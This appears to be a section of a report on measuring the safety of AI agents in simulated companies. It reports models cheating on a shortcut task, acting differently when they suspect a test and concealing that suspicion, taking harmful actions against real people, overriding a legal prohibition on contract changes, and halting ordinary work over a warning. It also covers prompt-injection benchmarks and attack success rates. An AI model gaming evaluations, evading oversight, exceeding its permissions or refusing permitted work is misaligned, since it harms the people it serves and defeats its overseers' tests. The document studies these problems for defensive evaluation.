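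The last column helps explain GPT-5.4's low rate. In 39 runs, GPT-5.4 stopped work because the simulated services displayed a warning that authentication was disabled. It avoided some harm by refusing to do anything. Among runs that ended in harm or safe completion, GPT-5.4 did harm in about 15%, Opus 4.6 in 32% and Flash-Lite in 47%. This is a rough measure, but it shows that two agents with the same unsafe action rate can pose different risks once they act.

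Without instructions on how to use the services, all six models had unsafe action rates of 0% to 4%, but none completed more than 8% of the ordinary tasks, and many runs ended within three steps. A company that saw only the unsafe action rate might choose an agent that couldn't find its tools. Reports should always give the unsafe action rate alongside the success rate and the rate of safe completion.

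Safety depended on the agent's software and instructions as well as the model. Flash-Lite's unsafe action rate was 23% in OpenClaw and 33% in Google's Gemini CLI, the top of the 7% to 33% range in the paper's summary. Guides to the services made agents more capable and more dangerous, while a prompt with safety rules offset part of the added danger. Li and colleagues wrote the rules after studying failures in a pilot on largely the same tasks, so the rules may help less on other tasks.

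### Instructions planted in documents

A planted instruction, usually called a prompt injection, is text that an attacker puts where an agent will read it, such as an email or a shared document. The attacker hopes the agent will treat it as a command from the user.

AgentDojo, which Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues published in 2024, was an early simulated environment for testing whether agents follow instructions that attackers place in tool results. Its tools covered office work, banking and travel. Code checked separately whether the agent completed the user's task and whether it achieved the attacker's goal, so an agent could do what the user wanted and still fail the security test.

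In one ClawsBench task, compliance with an instruction planted in a comment ranged from 0% for both Claude models to 90% for Flash-Lite in Gemini CLI. Most of the resistance seems to have been accidental. Across 7,224 runs of all tasks, only one agent explicitly identified a planted instruction, and Li and colleagues attribute the other cases of resistance to agents never reaching the text. Evaluators should therefore record whether the agent read the instruction and calculate the compliance rate only from runs in which it did.

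Agents can also wrongly reject legitimate instructions. One ClawsBench safety rule requires agents to reject instructions embedded in documents. Claude Sonnet 4.6 read a legal review that prohibited changes to five contracts, classified the prohibition as an embedded instruction, and changed all five. A good test needs both legitimate and malicious instructions in its documents.

The attacks in older tests are now too easy for some models. In its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic writes that its models have saturated most public benchmarks of this kind. Anthropic now uses attacks developed from a public competition run by the security company Gray Swan, in which 464 people made more than 272,000 attempts against 13 models. According to Gray Swan, an attack counted only if the agent did the harmful act and also hid it from the user. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude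 Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Judging whether the agent hid the act requires checking the conversation as well as the records, and the success rates exclude attacks that the user could have noticed.

The newer benchmark has 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks. Against Opus 5, a single attempt succeeded 0.2% of the time, and an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time. Against GPT-5.6 Sol, the success rates were 3.1% and 20.0%. Anthropic built the benchmark with Gray Swan, two government institutes and other developers, but the comparison is Anthropic's own.

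Fixed attacks can give false reassurance, because a real attacker can change the wording after each failure. Anthropic also used an automated attacker that had practised on the same 40 coding scenarios against earlier models. With 200 attempts per scenario, it succeeded in 0.56% of attempts on Opus 5 in its reasoning mode, but at least once in 13 of the 40 scenarios. Filters that check tool results for planted instructions reduced the 13 scenarios to four. Real attackers usually know less about the system, and repeated attempts may expose them. But for a company that accepts emails from anyone, the number of scenarios in which an attack succeeded matters more than the success rate per attempt.

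### What 120 clean runs show

Suppose an agent has a chance *p* of committing a violation in each run. The chance that *n* independent runs contain no violation is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still plausible, at the usual 95% confidence level, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3/*n*

An agent with no violations in 120 runs could still have a true violation rate of 2.5%, which would mean 25,000 violations in a million similar conversations. The true rate may be much lower, or zero, but 120 runs can't show that.

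ClawsBench runs each of its 24 safety tasks five times in each condition, for a total of 120 runs. These runs aren't independent, because an agent that ignores a suspicious comment once will probably ignore it again. A common approximation for the number of independent runs that repeated runs are worth is

*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

where *m* is the number of runs per task and ρ is the correlation between runs of the same task. With 24 tasks and five runs each:

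| Correlation between runs | Equivalent independent runs | Highest plausible rate | Violations per million conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 120 | 2.5% | 25,000 |
| 0.5 | 40 | 7.2% | 72,000 |
| 1 | 24 | 11.7% | 117,000 |

The attack results for GPT-5.6 Sol show such clustering. If every attempt had an independent 3.1% chance of success, at least one of 15 attempts would succeed about 38% of the time. The actual rate was 20.0%, presumably because some scenarios are much easier to attack than others.

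Some published margins of error hide the problem. ClawsBench reports a margin of 0% to 0% for conditions with no unsafe actions. Li and colleagues calculate margins by resampling the tasks they observed, and if none of those tasks contains a violation, no resample will either. The formula above gives a more realistic margin for a count of zero.

Ruling out a safety failure rate above one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 independent runs with no failures. Repeating a small set of tasks can't provide that many independent runs. If an agent always behaved the same way on the same task, a safety test as large as Thinkingbox, with 507 tasks and 20 runs of each, could only rule out rates above about 0.6%, even with no failures.

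The number of violations in production also depends on how often the opportunity arises. Li and colleagues designed their safety tasks to elicit violations, but most real conversations offer no such opportunity. If one conversation in 1,000 did, a 2.5% violation rate would mean 25 violations per million conversations instead of 25,000. A company can estimate this share from its logs, although attackers may increase it after launch.

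### How a simulation gives itself away

These calculations all assume that an agent behaves in a test as it would at work. An agent that notices or suspects a test, which researchers call test recognition or evaluation awareness, may behave differently.

Small details can reveal that an environment is simulated. *Can agents whose sole duty is to keep humans alive be hijacked (2026)* describes an environment in which agents look after a crew. Early versions had equipment readings of zero, timestamps that counted up from the start of the run, placeholder names for the crew and a clock that didn't move. The researchers ran the simulated plant for 24 hours before each test, used calendar dates and made the clock advance with every tool call.

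A simulated company can have the same faults. Its customers may all have opened their accounts on the same day, and its records may contain no misspelled addresses. Stock names, such as John Smith in τ²-bench's telecom domain, are another clue. Convenient temptations may be the hardest to disguise. An agent might have to tidy a folder of six files, including an unprotected list of salaries, and an outsider might then ask for that list. The coincidence suggests a test. In a real office, the list would be among thousands of dull files, and the request might come months later or never.

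*Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds (2026)* distinguishes between a model recognizing a test because the environment is unrealistic and recognizing it because of the task itself. Better records can reduce the first kind of recognition, but the second may be unavoidable. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study (2026)* points out that a model could reasonably suspect a test if its task is a high-stakes one that nobody gives to models in practice. This is less of a problem for customer service, where agents already handle refunds and private data.

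The case study's design separates the two causes, the environment and the tasks. AISI took real tasks from its own staff's use of a coding agent and reproduced them in the test environment. If a model can tell the originals from the reproductions, something in the environment reveals the test. If it can tell the reproductions from the safety tasks, something in the safety tasks reveals it. A company could do the same with ordinary support requests, after removing customers' personal details.

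### How often models suspect a test

Recent models often consider whether they are being evaluated. Claude Mythos 5.2 did so in 96% of runs in one of AISI's pre-release tests, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report. The figure doesn't show how often the model believed it was being evaluated, or whether it acted differently as a result.

Anthropic's own measure comes closer to answering that question. It uses tools that read a model's internal activity, and a judge model decides whether awareness of a test shaped a substantive choice. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports that this happened in 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts from an automated audit, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. But cheema objects that Anthropic barely estimates whether the choices became better or worse, which readers of the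 safety scores need to know.

Reading a model's written reasoning isn't enough to tell whether it has recognized an evaluation. In AISI's tests of Claude Opus 4.6, the model correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed its awareness in only 2.3% of interactions, according to IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness*. Its predecessor identified fewer evaluations (72%) but disclosed its awareness more often (11%). Anthropic also reported in June 2026 that Mythos 5 didn't always put its awareness into words. Written reasoning may also become less informative. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several properties that make monitoring models possible are weakening.

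### Recognition can hide misconduct or cause it

A model that suspects a safety test may behave better than it would at work. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes an experiment in which Claude Fable 5.2 was given a task with a tempting shortcut. The model cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when a sentence at the start of the prompt stated that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same sentence barely affected Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. The experiment covered one environment, and peralice calls it tentative. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) describes a similar pattern, in which covert harmful behaviour rose when researchers removed a model's awareness of the test and fell when they added it.

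*SayDo (2026)*, a benchmark of models that control simulated robots, found that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash behaved unsafely in 24% of hazardous runs in which it voiced suspicion that it was being tested and in 39% of the others. This comparison is weaker evidence, because more obviously dangerous tasks may have made the model both more suspicious and more careful.

But a model may also behave worse because it believes the situation isn't real. In one *SayDo* run, a model reasoned that it was in a simulated test and that refusing might be correct. It then carried out the hazardous action because "the eval probably wants the pour done". An agent that would protect a real customer might give away a stranger's order in a simulated shop for the same reason.

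Järviniemi and colleagues found signs of both problems when they ran eight models through 100 simulated hacking exercises. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, while Opus 5 did so in 1% and Opus 5.5 never did. However, the newer Claude models suspected a safety test far more often than Mythos 5, which mentioned one in only 2% of runs. The researchers can't tell how much of the improvement comes from better behaviour and how much from recognising the test. GPT-6 Astra attacked in 32% of runs, but it stated in 89% that its tool results were fabricated, so it might have acted differently on the real internet.

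Such behaviour should not be excused altogether, because a model can mistake real people for simulated ones. In the July incident, Mythos 5 described the person it attacked as part of the exercise. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organisations in 9 of 43 runs. When the AISI researchers questioned it later, it often gave poor reasons for thinking the person was simulated. One was that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, which many human programmers use.

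Evaluators can themselves lead an agent to mistake a real system for a simulated one. Anthropic describes four other incidents in which it told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected Claude to the real internet. A customer-service agent could make a similar mistake without being misinformed, because live databases often contain test accounts, placeholder names and implausible dates. If the agent ignores the rules whenever records look artificial, it could harm a real customer.

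### Making tests more realistic

Researchers have two main ways to make a test harder to recognise. One is to improve an invented environment, for example with a filter that scores each simulated event for realism and returns low-scoring events for revision. The other is to start with real work. One method replays a real agent's session and adds the test at the end. OpenAI's method, described in the previous section, has a new model continue recorded conversations. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* reports that models mentioned tests about as rarely in these conversations as in production, and much less often than in traditional evaluations.

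*Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* cites a study of Gemini agents by Kirk and colleagues in which more realistic environments and fewer nudges to misbehave reduced measured sabotage to near zero. The earlier sabotage may have been a response to the nudges or to an obviously artificial setting. Or the agents may have behaved well in the realistic version because they had fewer reasons to misbehave. Changing realism and nudges separately would help distinguish these explanations.

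A builder can measure the effect in a simulated company by running the same safety tasks in three versions: unchanged, with a sentence saying the company is simulated, and with a sentence saying the agent's behaviour is being tested. If the violation rate is higher in the second version than in the first, the agent may be committing some violations in the unchanged tasks because it believes nothing is real. If the rate is lower in the third, the agent may be avoiding some violations in the unchanged tasks because it suspects a test. Similar rates in all three are reassuring but don't prove that the agent would behave the same way in production, since it may have recognised the test in every version.

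### What a clean result supports

Suppose a bank tests an agent in 300 different situations where it could disclose a customer's data, and the agent never does so while still completing most of the tasks. This is good evidence that it would disclose data in fewer than about 1% of similar situations. The estimate applies only to the model, prompt and tools the bank tested, and only if the agent treats real customers as it treated the simulated ones.

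The result doesn't show whether the agent would follow rules that the tasks never tested, such as not closing the wrong account. It is also weak evidence of how the agent would handle determined attackers. After 6,000 attempts to plant instructions had failed in one test, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) still advised against using an agent where a successful attack could do irreversible damage. By the earlier formula, 6,000 failures suggest that fewer than one in 2,000 attempts would succeed, but only if future attacks resemble those in the test, and attackers look for ones that don't.

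A violation is more informative than a clean run because it proves that the agent can do the harmful act under some conditions. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating a violation as important evidence even if the model's output described its surroundings as simulated. The bank can then remove the clues that pointed to a simulation and rerun the task. It can withhold the permission that made the harm possible until it knows why the violation occurred.
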